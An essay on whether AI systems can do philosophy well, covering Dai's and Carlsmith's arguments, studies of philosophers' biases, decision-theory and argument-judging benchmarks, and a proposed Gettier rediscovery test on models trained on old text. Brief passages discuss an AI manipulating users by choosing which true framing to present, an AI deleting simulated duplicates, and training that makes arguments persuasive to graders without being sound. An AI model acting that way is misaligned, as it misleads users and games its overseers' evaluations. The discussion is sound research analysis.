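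One critic of the argument said an AI that decided 2 + 2 = 5 would soon get feedback by failing at practical tasks, but an AI with a terrible moral theory might never run into trouble. Another commenter thought philosophy is distinctive in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, and gave taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as an example. A third disputed the example, replying that some people who take both boxes don't regard a fully predictable choice as free, so they plan only for the case in which the predictor could be wrong.

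### Finding the right parts

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which won a prize in an essay competition on automating philosophy, Ruthenis gives a more specific reason to expect general intelligence to be enough. Ruthenis describes philosophy as taking a confusing part of the world and looking for a few concepts that let people study its pieces separately. For example, chemists who know about atoms and molecules can study one reaction without studying all the others.

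The test for a good set of high-level facts, H, is close to the mediation condition for Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents. For example, if you know how fast a gear is spinning and what metal it is made of, you learn little more about one tooth by looking at another.

The same concepts also have to work for other examples. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Many materials get lighter when they burn, so phlogiston seemed to have weight. But metals get heavier, so in metals it had to have negative weight. Chemists were fitting the concept to each experiment separately.

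Ruthenis distinguishes finding new concepts from using existing ones. Predicting how a local election will affect the world economy may take great intelligence, but it uses concepts people already have. Ruthenis counts finding new concepts as philosophical reasoning, whether a physicist or a company founder does it. Ruthenis argues that good concepts save so much computation that any efficient general intelligence would learn to find them, and would therefore become good at philosophy.

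Much of this conclusion comes from the essay's definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can discover new abstractions in any environment that has them. The essay also considers researchers who invent new concepts in their own field but are bad at philosophy. Ruthenis suggests that they could do philosophy but aren't interested. The many-skills view explains their poor philosophy equally well, and the only way to find out which explanation is right is to get them to try.

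The account also fits some problems better than others. In Newcomb's problem, philosophers already distinguish what a choice causes from what it indicates, but they still disagree about how many boxes to take. In ethics, Ruthenis grants that somebody has to decide which judgments to include before looking for the concepts behind them. For example, people might leave out the values of violent criminals when working out what their society should aim for. That decision is an ethical judgment, and searching for structure in the data can't replace it.

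### Proposing, evaluating and changing

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides philosophical work into stages instead of topics: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state. Reading Gettier's paper may persuade a student to reject one definition of knowledge and also change her hidden state. For example, she may start checking every definition she meets for lucky true beliefs, though nobody could see that change from one of her essays.

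An AI could be equally good at evaluating arguments in ethics, logic and physics but poor at proposing arguments in any of them. Its competence would then be general across subjects but limited to some skills, and testing it only on grading arguments would not reveal the weakness.

Engineers might try to fill the gap by generating a huge number of arguments and keeping those that the evaluator rates highest. Dai thinks there is some chance this would work, but he wouldn't be confident in it without a better understanding of philosophy. Suppose the evaluator gives its top rating to one in every 10,000 bad arguments. If it rates a hundred bad arguments, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them gets the top rating, but if it rates a million, about a hundred will, and the search will keep them along with the good ones.

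A commenter described how solving particular problems might lead to a general ability. Philosophers would solve many problems and notice a few "generators" that produce solutions in several areas, such as ways of translating a problem into a standard form. They would then look for reasons to think the generators would work on new problems. Armstrong's way of turning questions about self-location into choices between bets could be a small example. The commenter was pessimistic about finding the general method first, comparing it to programming a robot to walk, which is much harder than walking. Dai replied that people already know how to do philosophy, though slowly, and he put more weight on other routes.

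Another reader proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and testing them against held-out examples of human reasoning. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test. This worry is much more serious if philosophical competence is many skills, because success on the tested problems would then be weak evidence of success on the rest.

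### Being able to and being disposed to

An AI with a general capacity for philosophy might still use it in ways people would reject. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, made this point in January 2026 in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. By "human-like philosophy" he means philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because some questions may have no correct answer. One of his examples is whether existing moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs. Even if there is no correct answer, people may care that an AI extends those practices as they would.

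Carlsmith separates capability, which is being good at this kind of philosophy, from disposition, which is doing it. He expects capability to come eventually, because a superintelligence could work out how humans would reason about a new case, but it might come too late for earlier systems that people want to use for safety research. He worries more about disposition, since an AI could know how humans would reason and still reason differently.

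Manipulation is his main example. Suppose an AI can describe a plan in two ways, both true, and can predict that the user will approve the plan under one description and reject it under the other. The AI can't find out which description is manipulative by asking the user, because the wording of that question raises the same problem. The AI itself has to extend the human idea of manipulation to this case, and it has to be disposed to do so in a way people would endorse.

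Deleting the duplicates may also be a failure of disposition. If the AI could have written a good essay about them, it had the ability but didn't use it on a task that looked like maintenance. An exam whose questions are clearly philosophical can't detect this failure. Human philosophers show something similar. *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, an online forum post, cites studies of everyday behaviour such as voting and returning library books, in which philosophers often had much the same biases as other people.

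Carlsmith doesn't think everything depends on getting philosophy right. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that people don't want it to kill them or lie about its motives, and people recover from most philosophical mistakes. He would first build AIs that are safe in these obvious ways, then use them to help with the harder questions.

Dai objected in the comments that AIs might become better than humans at almost everything except philosophy, and that by then it would be too late to stop. He later added that there could be a way out if the AIs realised they were bad at philosophy and understood why this is dangerous, but he thought they would probably lack that ability too. He also pointed out that philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. An AI that does human-like philosophy would therefore have to follow one tradition, copy all of them or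 find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

If years of training produce a general capacity for good philosophical judgment, professional philosophers should have it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, based on the trolley problem, someone saves five people either by switching a runaway boxcar towards one person or by pushing one person in front of it. The table shows how many people rated the two acts as equally good or bad.

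| Group | Saw switching first | Saw pushing first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order also affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who saw switching first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw pushing first.

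The philosopher Regina Rini found this puzzling, because experts on such cases should remember what they think about them. Perhaps the philosophers whose answers changed had never formed a view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. They asked the philosophers whether they knew the cases, had expertise on them and already had a stable opinion. They also told half the participants to consider other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

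None of this reduced the effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when switching came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The effect on the doctrine of double effect did not reappear.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants to choose between two programmes for responding to disasters, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the descriptions mentioned how many would die, but only 32% did when they mentioned how many would be saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

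A shift of 19 points could come from one philosopher in five, so the order of the boxcar cases may not affect most philosophers. But arguments often rest on several judgments. If each of five judgments has an independent 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is 33%.

Studies of other biases have had similar results. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) identified experts by testing their knowledge of the free will debate, and found that extraversion still influenced the experts' judgments. A later study of five biases, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), found that some also affected expert ethicists, though the ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

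These results count against the idea that philosophical training gives people general protection from irrelevant influences. They are weaker evidence for the many-skills view, which predicts that ethicists will at least do better on the cases they know best. Philosophers may be good at making and criticising arguments without having reliable first reactions. In these experiments, participants typically gave their ratings in a minute or two, whereas philosophers can spend months on an argument and then have colleagues criticise it.

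### What studying philosophy improves

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also summarise earlier research on reasoning. Philosophers did better than comparison groups on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of simple problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In a 1991 study, philosophy graduate students were much better than several other groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence.

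Such comparisons can't separate training from selection, because people who already reason well may be more likely to study philosophy. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez tried to address this in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), using data on more than half a million American undergraduates. Philosophy students did better than others on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, even after Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for differences at the start of university. This is some evidence that studying philosophy improves reasoning in general. But the tests didn't include philosophical problems, so the results don't show whether studying ethics makes someone better at metaphysics.

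Other studies found that gains from training didn't carry over to other tasks. In 1986, Patricia Cheng and colleagues tested undergraduates who had taken a 40-hour course in formal logic. The students had to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". If the cards show A, D, 4 and 7, the answer is A and 7, but most people choose wrongly. The course didn't improve the students' performance, although the task uses the logic they had studied.

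Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a similar result for professional philosophers. They were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring what a word usually suggests when the context rules it out, such as the suggestion that someone who "sees" the flaw in an argument is looking at something. But they were just as prone as the undergraduates to the bias that this skill seemed most likely to prevent. If a skill can fail to transfer between tasks this similar, we shouldn't assume that skill at the Sleeping Beauty problem transfers to questions about animal suffering.

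### Specialists on Newcomb's problem

The 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers included Newcomb's problem. About 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and the rest were undecided or gave another answer. Among roughly 30 specialists in decision theory, 61% favoured both boxes and 26% favoured one.

A much larger share of specialists than of all philosophers favoured taking both boxes, mainly because more specialists took a side. Among those who took a side, about 70% of specialists and 60% of all philosophers favoured both boxes. There were so few specialists that this gap amounts to about three people.

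Even a large gap would be hard to interpret. Specialists might favour both boxes because they understand the arguments better, because their teachers favoured both boxes, or because people with that intuition are more likely to become decision theorists. The survey also didn't test for transfer, meaning whether learning decision theory changes how well people answer questions in another field. Researchers could test that by asking students ethics questions before and after a decision theory course. They would still need a scoring method that philosophers with different views could accept.

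## How current AI systems do on philosophical questions

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested how well language models reason about Newcomb-like problems and which views they favour. Their *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024) contains two kinds of question. Capability questions, such as what a given theory recommends, have a right answer that people on every side can accept. Attitude questions ask what the model would do or which theory it prefers.

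Suppose two copies of an AI each decide whether to pay $4 so that the other gets $10. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the $4, because paying doesn't cause the other copy to pay. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) pays, because if it pays, its copy almost certainly will too, and each will end up $6 ahead. "What does EDT recommend here?" is a capability question, and "Would you pay?" is an attitude question.

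Models that did better on the capability questions in 2024 were also more likely to favour evidential decision theory (EDT) and to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The current version of the question set, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing.

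Anthropic again found a connection between skill and attitude in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Most human specialists in decision theory favour taking both boxes, which is evidence against the idea that understanding the subject leads a mind towards EDT. Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides skill, including what text they learned from, and these differences might explain the correlation. Training can change the attitude too. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, became more sympathetic to CDT after reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself.

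*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal check of seven models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. The six that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. These answers fit functional decision theory better than the textbook version of evidential decision theory, though many supporters of evidential decision theory would smoke too.

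The check also included a version of Newcomb's problem with $1,001 in the opaque box instead of $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010, so a follower of EDT should switch to taking both. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box. The models answered only a few prompts each, so this is weak evidence about any one of them, but it suggests that a model's answer to the famous version of a problem doesn't reveal what rule it would follow in a new one.

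### Judging arguments

Nobody can mark a model right or wrong on whether utilitarianism is true, but it is easier to agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is good, especially when the argument it attacks is in front of you. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated almost all of them, and five other people rated some. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is, how successful the attack is and whether its claims are true, and then gave it an overall rating.

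One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique targets the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

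Cooper and colleagues scored each model on pairs of critiques of the same text. If Cooper rated one critique 0.9 and the other 0.3, a model that ranked them in the wrong order got an error of 0.6, and a model that ranked them correctly got an error of zero.

| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
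| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Most of these averages are uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 may be luck, but its lead over GPT-4o probably isn't. A model that understood none of the philosophy could also improve its score by recognising writing style, because AI-written critiques in the dataset tend to be weak and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong.

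### Combining three tests

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of this dataset with DTBench and a test of consistency.

| Test | What the model does | Weight in the index | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 texts | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 20% | 100 |
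| DTBench | Answers the 407 capability questions | 20% | 100 |

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Because experts disagree somewhat, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The best possible score on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the highest score was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the limit on LMCA in about a year.

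In the consistency test, separate copies of a model answer related questions. If one copy gives a 30% chance that fish feel pain, and another gives a 40% chance that they do *and* that their pain matters morally, at least one estimate is wrong, because the second claim can't be more likely than the first. Failures like this are a good reason to distrust a model's answers about fish. Passing is less informative, since a model that gave every claim a 50% chance would pass this particular check.

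LMCA also can't show that a model is a better philosopher than the raters. If a model noticed a flaw that all of them missed, its ratings would differ from theirs and its score would fall. Cooper reduced this problem in the 2025 dataset by going back over her largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges. The raters also spent seven or eight hours discussing about 50 arguments that several of them had rated independently. This would catch many slips, but not a mistake that everyone involved found convincing.

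### Whether the scores rise together

Newer models are generally better at all three tests, and also at mathematics and programming. This is what you would expect if philosophy needs only general intelligence. However, almost every ability of language models has improved since 2024, so two abilities could improve together even if they are largely unrelated.

Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning is more informative, because developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming. In the 2025 dataset, extended reasoning made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that training on questions with checkable answers doesn't carry over to philosophical ones. Their finding may be out of date, because it comes from models released by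 September 2025 and developers have since changed their training.

The newer index also partly separates philosophical ability from general ability. Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash are their companies' best models on many other tests, but Cooper and colleagues found that none of them was its company's best on the index. Models also score much closer to the maximum on DTBench than on LMCA, so a model can be nearly perfect at working out what a decision theory recommends and still be mediocre at recognising a good argument.

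Results from outside philosophy are similar. *ArgBench (2026)* combines 46 tasks, such as finding the claims in a text, identifying a speaker's perspective and writing arguments. Larger models did better on most of them, but judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill. Training on one task often failed to improve performance on others, though it looked promising for some tasks that involved judging quality or reasoning.

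Other researchers have started to test whether models can apply a philosophical view, not only describe it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee et al., 2026) tests understanding and application separately, because judges who read the same statutes can reach different verdicts if they disagree about what law is. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt et al., 2026) tests whether twelve leading models can reason step by step from a given moral principle to a verdict. Most tests of AI moral reasoning measure only whether a model's values resemble people's, which is closer to what DTBench's attitude questions measure.

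Across these results, general ability clearly helps with judging arguments, but a model that improves in one area may improve less in another.

### Reasons for optimism

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. The post gives three reasons for optimism:

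1. Philosophers rarely need experiments, so AI could make progress in philosophy quickly.
2. Humans know some things that nobody can verify, although evolution didn't select for philosophical ability. People could probably reproduce in AI whatever makes this possible, especially if they trained for it.
3. Advanced AI would supply an enormous amount of intellectual work, and people could use some of it to find better ways of making AI good at philosophy.

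The first reason is about speed, but AI that argues quickly can also make mistakes quickly. The second is stronger, because the comparison with humans shows that knowledge is possible without verification. We know, for example, that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, though nobody will ever see them again. But Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know that the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty is right, and plenty of halfers feel just as sure that it's wrong. So the comparison doesn't help much with questions on which careful people disagree. The post admits a difficulty with the third reason, which is that recognising a good way to make AI philosophical may already require being good at philosophy.

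A scenario called "GPT10 and Claude 8" assumes that AI keeps its present form and improves. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. Their successors might become better than the best human philosophers at raising objections and stating claims precisely, without gaining any new ability to settle old disputes. People would probably still miss most of the value the future could have, but they would get sensible decision-makers who think carefully about moral questions.

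Philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and train them to improve. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher, for example, though they couldn't have written his books. But Claude Opus 4 misjudged the Aunt Dahlia critique, and a grader that made the same mistake would train the next system to repeat it.

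Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several AI systems that reason in different ways, such as by giving different weight to intuition and simplicity. People would test which system does best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust its answers to questions nobody can check. The plan depends on good reasoning carrying over from the questions people can check to those they can't. Even if it does, two systems could forecast equally well but give different weight to moral intuitions. People couldn't tell from the checkable questions which system to trust, much as the labelled photographs in Aligned AI's benchmark couldn't show whether to read the word or the face.

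### What training rewards

Dai doubts that this kind of training will produce good philosophy. A developer can reward a model for a correct calculation, but the reward for a philosophical argument depends on whether people or other models think it looks good. Training may therefore make arguments more convincing to graders without making them sounder. Dai also thinks people often fail to recognise good philosophy, so hiring more human graders might not help.

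Suppose graders compare two essays on whether to delete a duplicate of a simulated person. One is careful and reaches no firm conclusion, while the other is fluent but contains a hidden mistake. If graders prefer the fluent essay 60% of the time, collecting a million more comparisons won't correct the error, because the model will only learn their preference more accurately.

Cooper and colleagues similarly worried that training models to please users might damage the models' judgment, and that safety training might make them less willing to question accepted ideas. Instead, they found that newer and more capable models generally judged arguments better. This counts against the simplest version of Dai's worry, in which models get more persuasive but no wiser. But the test measures agreement with experts, so it can't rule out that models are learning to share the experts' mistakes.

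In 2024, Dai compared AI philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which were often badly wrong even when the rest of the picture was good. The comparison shows how an ability can lag behind others that seem closely related. But it may be too hopeful, because anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, and developers could use complaints about such errors to improve their models.

A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* pointed out that if philosophical questions have no right answers, people would have more reason to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing decisions to AI. There would be no truth for different AI systems to converge on, and nothing to correct a bad start.

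### Where answers can be checked

Progress has been much faster in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. OpenAI also credits it with helping to solve long-standing open problems.

Cooper and colleagues say that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof. They cite the 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR concluded that AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, but seemed exceptionally strong on problems where they could try many approaches and easily check their progress.

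A proof can settle only some of the questions in philosophy. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting. Whether a list of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself is a mathematical question, and AI can now help answer such questions with little effort. What a voting rule *should* do is a philosophical question, which a proof can't answer.

William MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that ChatGPT Pro had helped him formalise parts of a new theory of population ethics that were beyond his mathematical training. The theory holds that variety is valuable in itself, so additional copies of the same life add less and less value.

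Someone still has to choose how quickly the value of each additional copy falls. If 100 identical happy lives are worth the square root of 100, or 10 ordinary lives, they are better than eight lives that are all different. If they are worth 1 + ln(100), or about 5.6 ordinary lives, the eight different lives are better. An AI could derive the consequences of both formulas in seconds, and proof-checking software could confirm the derivations. But such software checks only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, so it can't show which formula correctly describes what copies are worth.

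This makes it more practical to work on particular problems, at least where people can recognise a bad consequence. A philosopher who might previously have had time to try two definitions could try fifty and discard those with absurd results. Researchers who list the properties they want from a theory, as MIRI's researchers did for logical uncertainty, could also find out sooner whether any theory can have them all.

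The remaining work limits the gain. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight spent on proofs and two on choosing definitions and judging whether they fit. If AI makes the proofs instant, the project still takes two months. Further improvement in mathematics can't shorten it. People who check the definitions less carefully to save time could end up with a correct proof about the wrong thing.

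## Testing AI on philosophical advances withheld from its training

In a rediscovery test, researchers train a model only on text from before a philosophical advance, describe the problem people faced at the time, and see whether the model produces the answer that somebody later found. Most tests of AI philosophy instead compare a model's answers with the views of living experts, so they can't show whether the model could produce an idea those experts had missed.

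The best-known version of this test comes from physics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

### The 2019 exchange

In 2019, a commenter on Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a similar test for philosophy, checking models of philosophy against "held-out" human reasoning, meaning examples that the developers had kept out of training. He doubted that people could ever know they had solved metaphilosophy, so he also wanted to check the models against one another. Their answers wouldn't have to be identical, as long as each model's answers were acceptable and not disastrous by the others' standards. If this continued as the models improved, people could start to trust actions that most of the models rated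 as good.

Dai objected that the models might fail on whole classes of problems nobody had thought to test. He thought the plan could work, but that it was much riskier than either coming to understand philosophy at least as well as people understand mathematics and science, or putting some of the best philosophers and AI researchers in a safe place and letting them think without time pressure.

The commenter didn't mention training cut-off dates, but they help with Dai's objection. Nobody in 1962 had a category for Newcomb's problem, so a model trained only on text up to that year would be as unprepared for it as people were. Success on several problems like this would be some evidence that the model can handle classes of question its builders didn't foresee. It would be weaker evidence about the classes Dai worries about, because people eventually found Newcomb's problem but may never find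 some of those.

### Models trained on old text

Several groups have recently trained language models only on old text. In the table, parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Text ends in | Parameters | Tokens of old text | How the developers tried to keep later text out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | Software that rejects documents with anachronistic phrases |
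| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | Rules that remove library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion | Dropping documents with doubtful dates |

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM and compares it with similar models. In the discussion of iamwil's forum post *History LLMs* (2025), Ranke-4B developer Daniel Göttlich answered a question about text from after the cut-off. His team uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones, and checks during training that the model is learning facts from before the cut-off and not from after it.

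None of these projects has reported a rediscovery in philosophy. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether a model like talkie could arrive at later inventions and discoveries, including Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but don't report trying it. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted a version of Hassabis's test.

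The closest result to one in mathematics is that talkie can write very simple computer programs, although its training text ends before digital computers existed. In one case, Levine and colleagues showed it example programs and one that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie correctly wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but all its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples.

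Turing's paper would make a good philosophical target for talkie, because the paper's main achievement was to define mechanical procedure. But Hilbert and Ackermann set out the decision problem in German, and talkie learned mostly from English text, so the prompt would have to explain the problem without hinting at the clerk and his tape.

### A test using Gettier's paper

Gettier's 1963 paper against defining knowledge as justified true belief is a convenient test case because it is short, most philosophers accept its conclusion, and judges can check a new counterexample without agreeing on what knowledge is.

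**The corpus.** Researchers collect English books, newspapers and journals up to the end of 1962 and train a model on them. They date each journal issue separately and leave out introductions and footnotes that editors added later. They also train an otherwise identical model on text up to the end of 1947.

The model receives ten versions of a question in the style of the period, such as "Some writers hold that a man knows a thing when it is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for believing it. Is this account satisfactory?" The wording leaves open whether the account is too strict, too loose or correct, and it doesn't mention luck or ask for a counterexample. University exam papers from the 1950s would be a good source of such questions, because the people who wrote them couldn't have been hinting at Gettier.

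The model answers each version 300 times, which gives 3,000 answers. If it finds a Gettier case only once in every 1,000 attempts, there is still a 95% chance that at least one appears.

Three specialists in the theory of knowledge judge the answers. They look for one that describes a person whose belief is justified but true only by luck, and that concludes that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Each judge would need 250 hours to spend five minutes on every answer, so a modern AI system first removes the hopeless ones. The judges don't know which model or prompt produced an answer. The answers they read include flawed cases written by other philosophers, such as one where the person has no good grounds for the belief, to measure how often the judges accept a bad answer.

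As a control, the model also assesses the simpler claim that knowledge is just true belief. Plato answered this claim in the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates points out that a skilled speaker can persuade a jury of something true that only an eyewitness could know. That argument is in the training text, so a reasonably capable model should be able to reproduce it.

The researchers should publish their standard for a pass before they begin. A reasonable one would be:

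1. At least half the answers to the control question give Plato's argument or an equally good one.
2. At least two judges accept 30 or more of the 3,000 answers, with accepted answers to at least five of the ten versions, and the judges accept fewer than one in 500 of the flawed cases.
3. When the model sees one accepted answer among nine of its rejected ones, it picks the accepted answer as the strongest at least half the time. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.
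4. No accepted answer closely copies a case in the training text, and checks for later text find nothing about Gettier.

The third condition is needed because a model could produce a good case by chance among thousands of answers without being able to recognise it. Researchers could also look for signs of the hidden state from Dai's account of philosophical reasoning. After the model has produced a case, they could give it a different definition in the same conversation and see whether it starts checking for lucky true beliefs without a reminder.

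The control makes it easier to interpret a failure:

| | Passes the control | Fails the control |
|---|---|---|
| Produces Gettier cases | Evidence that it can make the advance | Probably a leak or a judging error |
| Doesn't produce them | Evidence that it can repeat such arguments but not find this one | Too weak for the test to show much |

### Leaks and precursors

Gettier's paper is only about a thousand words long, so it would be easy to miss in a corpus of billions. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to library records that date a journal by the year its series began, which let volumes from decades after the cut-off through the filter. Gettier published in *Analysis*, which began in 1933, so the same dating error would put his paper in the training text of a model with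 a 1962 cut-off.

Tests for leaks can also miss them. Luo and colleagues tested talkie on 1,025 events after its cut-off, and it never gave both the correct year and correct details. Yet Levine and colleagues report that talkie has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks can appear rare simply because a model has poor recall of events in general. Even for events before its cut-off, talkie gave the right year and details only 34.5% of the time, and the better version of TypewriterLM did so only 6.2% of the time.

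A more direct check would measure how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, as both groups did for historical events. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. Researchers could compare Gettier's paper with other papers from the same 1963 volume. If the model predicted Gettier's unusually well, they should suspect a leak.

Even a small chance of a leak matters when success would be surprising. For example, a tester might think there is a 10% chance that the model can make the advance by itself and, if it can't, a 5% chance that it learned the answer from a leak. If either the ability or the leak would produce a pass half the time, then after a pass there would still be about a 31% chance that the model had only remembered the answer.

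Modern ideas can also enter a model after its main training. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers while they trained it to follow instructions, and they acknowledge that this inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour. A judge trained on discussions of Gettier might reward answers that raise concerns about luck. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by building TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common grammatical words.

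Precursors are harder to deal with, because they belong in the training corpus. In 1948, Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. The man's belief about the time is true, and he seems to have good grounds for it, but he doesn't know the time. Russell used the example to show that knowledge is more than true belief, but didn't apply it to justified true belief. A model that repeated the example and concluded, as Gettier did, that justified true belief isn't sufficient for knowledge would have made progress, though less than if it had invented a case.

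The second model, whose training text ends in 1947, would help to measure that step. If only the 1962 model produced Gettier cases, Russell's clock or other work from those fifteen years probably helped. If both models did, the clock wasn't necessary. But there would still be earlier precursors in the training text. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912, Russell had already described a man who correctly believes that the late prime minister's name begins with B, but only because he has the wrong prime minister in mind. Even TypewriterLM's training text could include this example.

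### Weak models and generous prompts

Old text also limits how capable a model can be. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6% on the harder part of a school science test, where guessing gets about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scored 51.6%. Some of the difference comes from the modern language used in tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

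Bad transcriptions also make training less effective. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance they got from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

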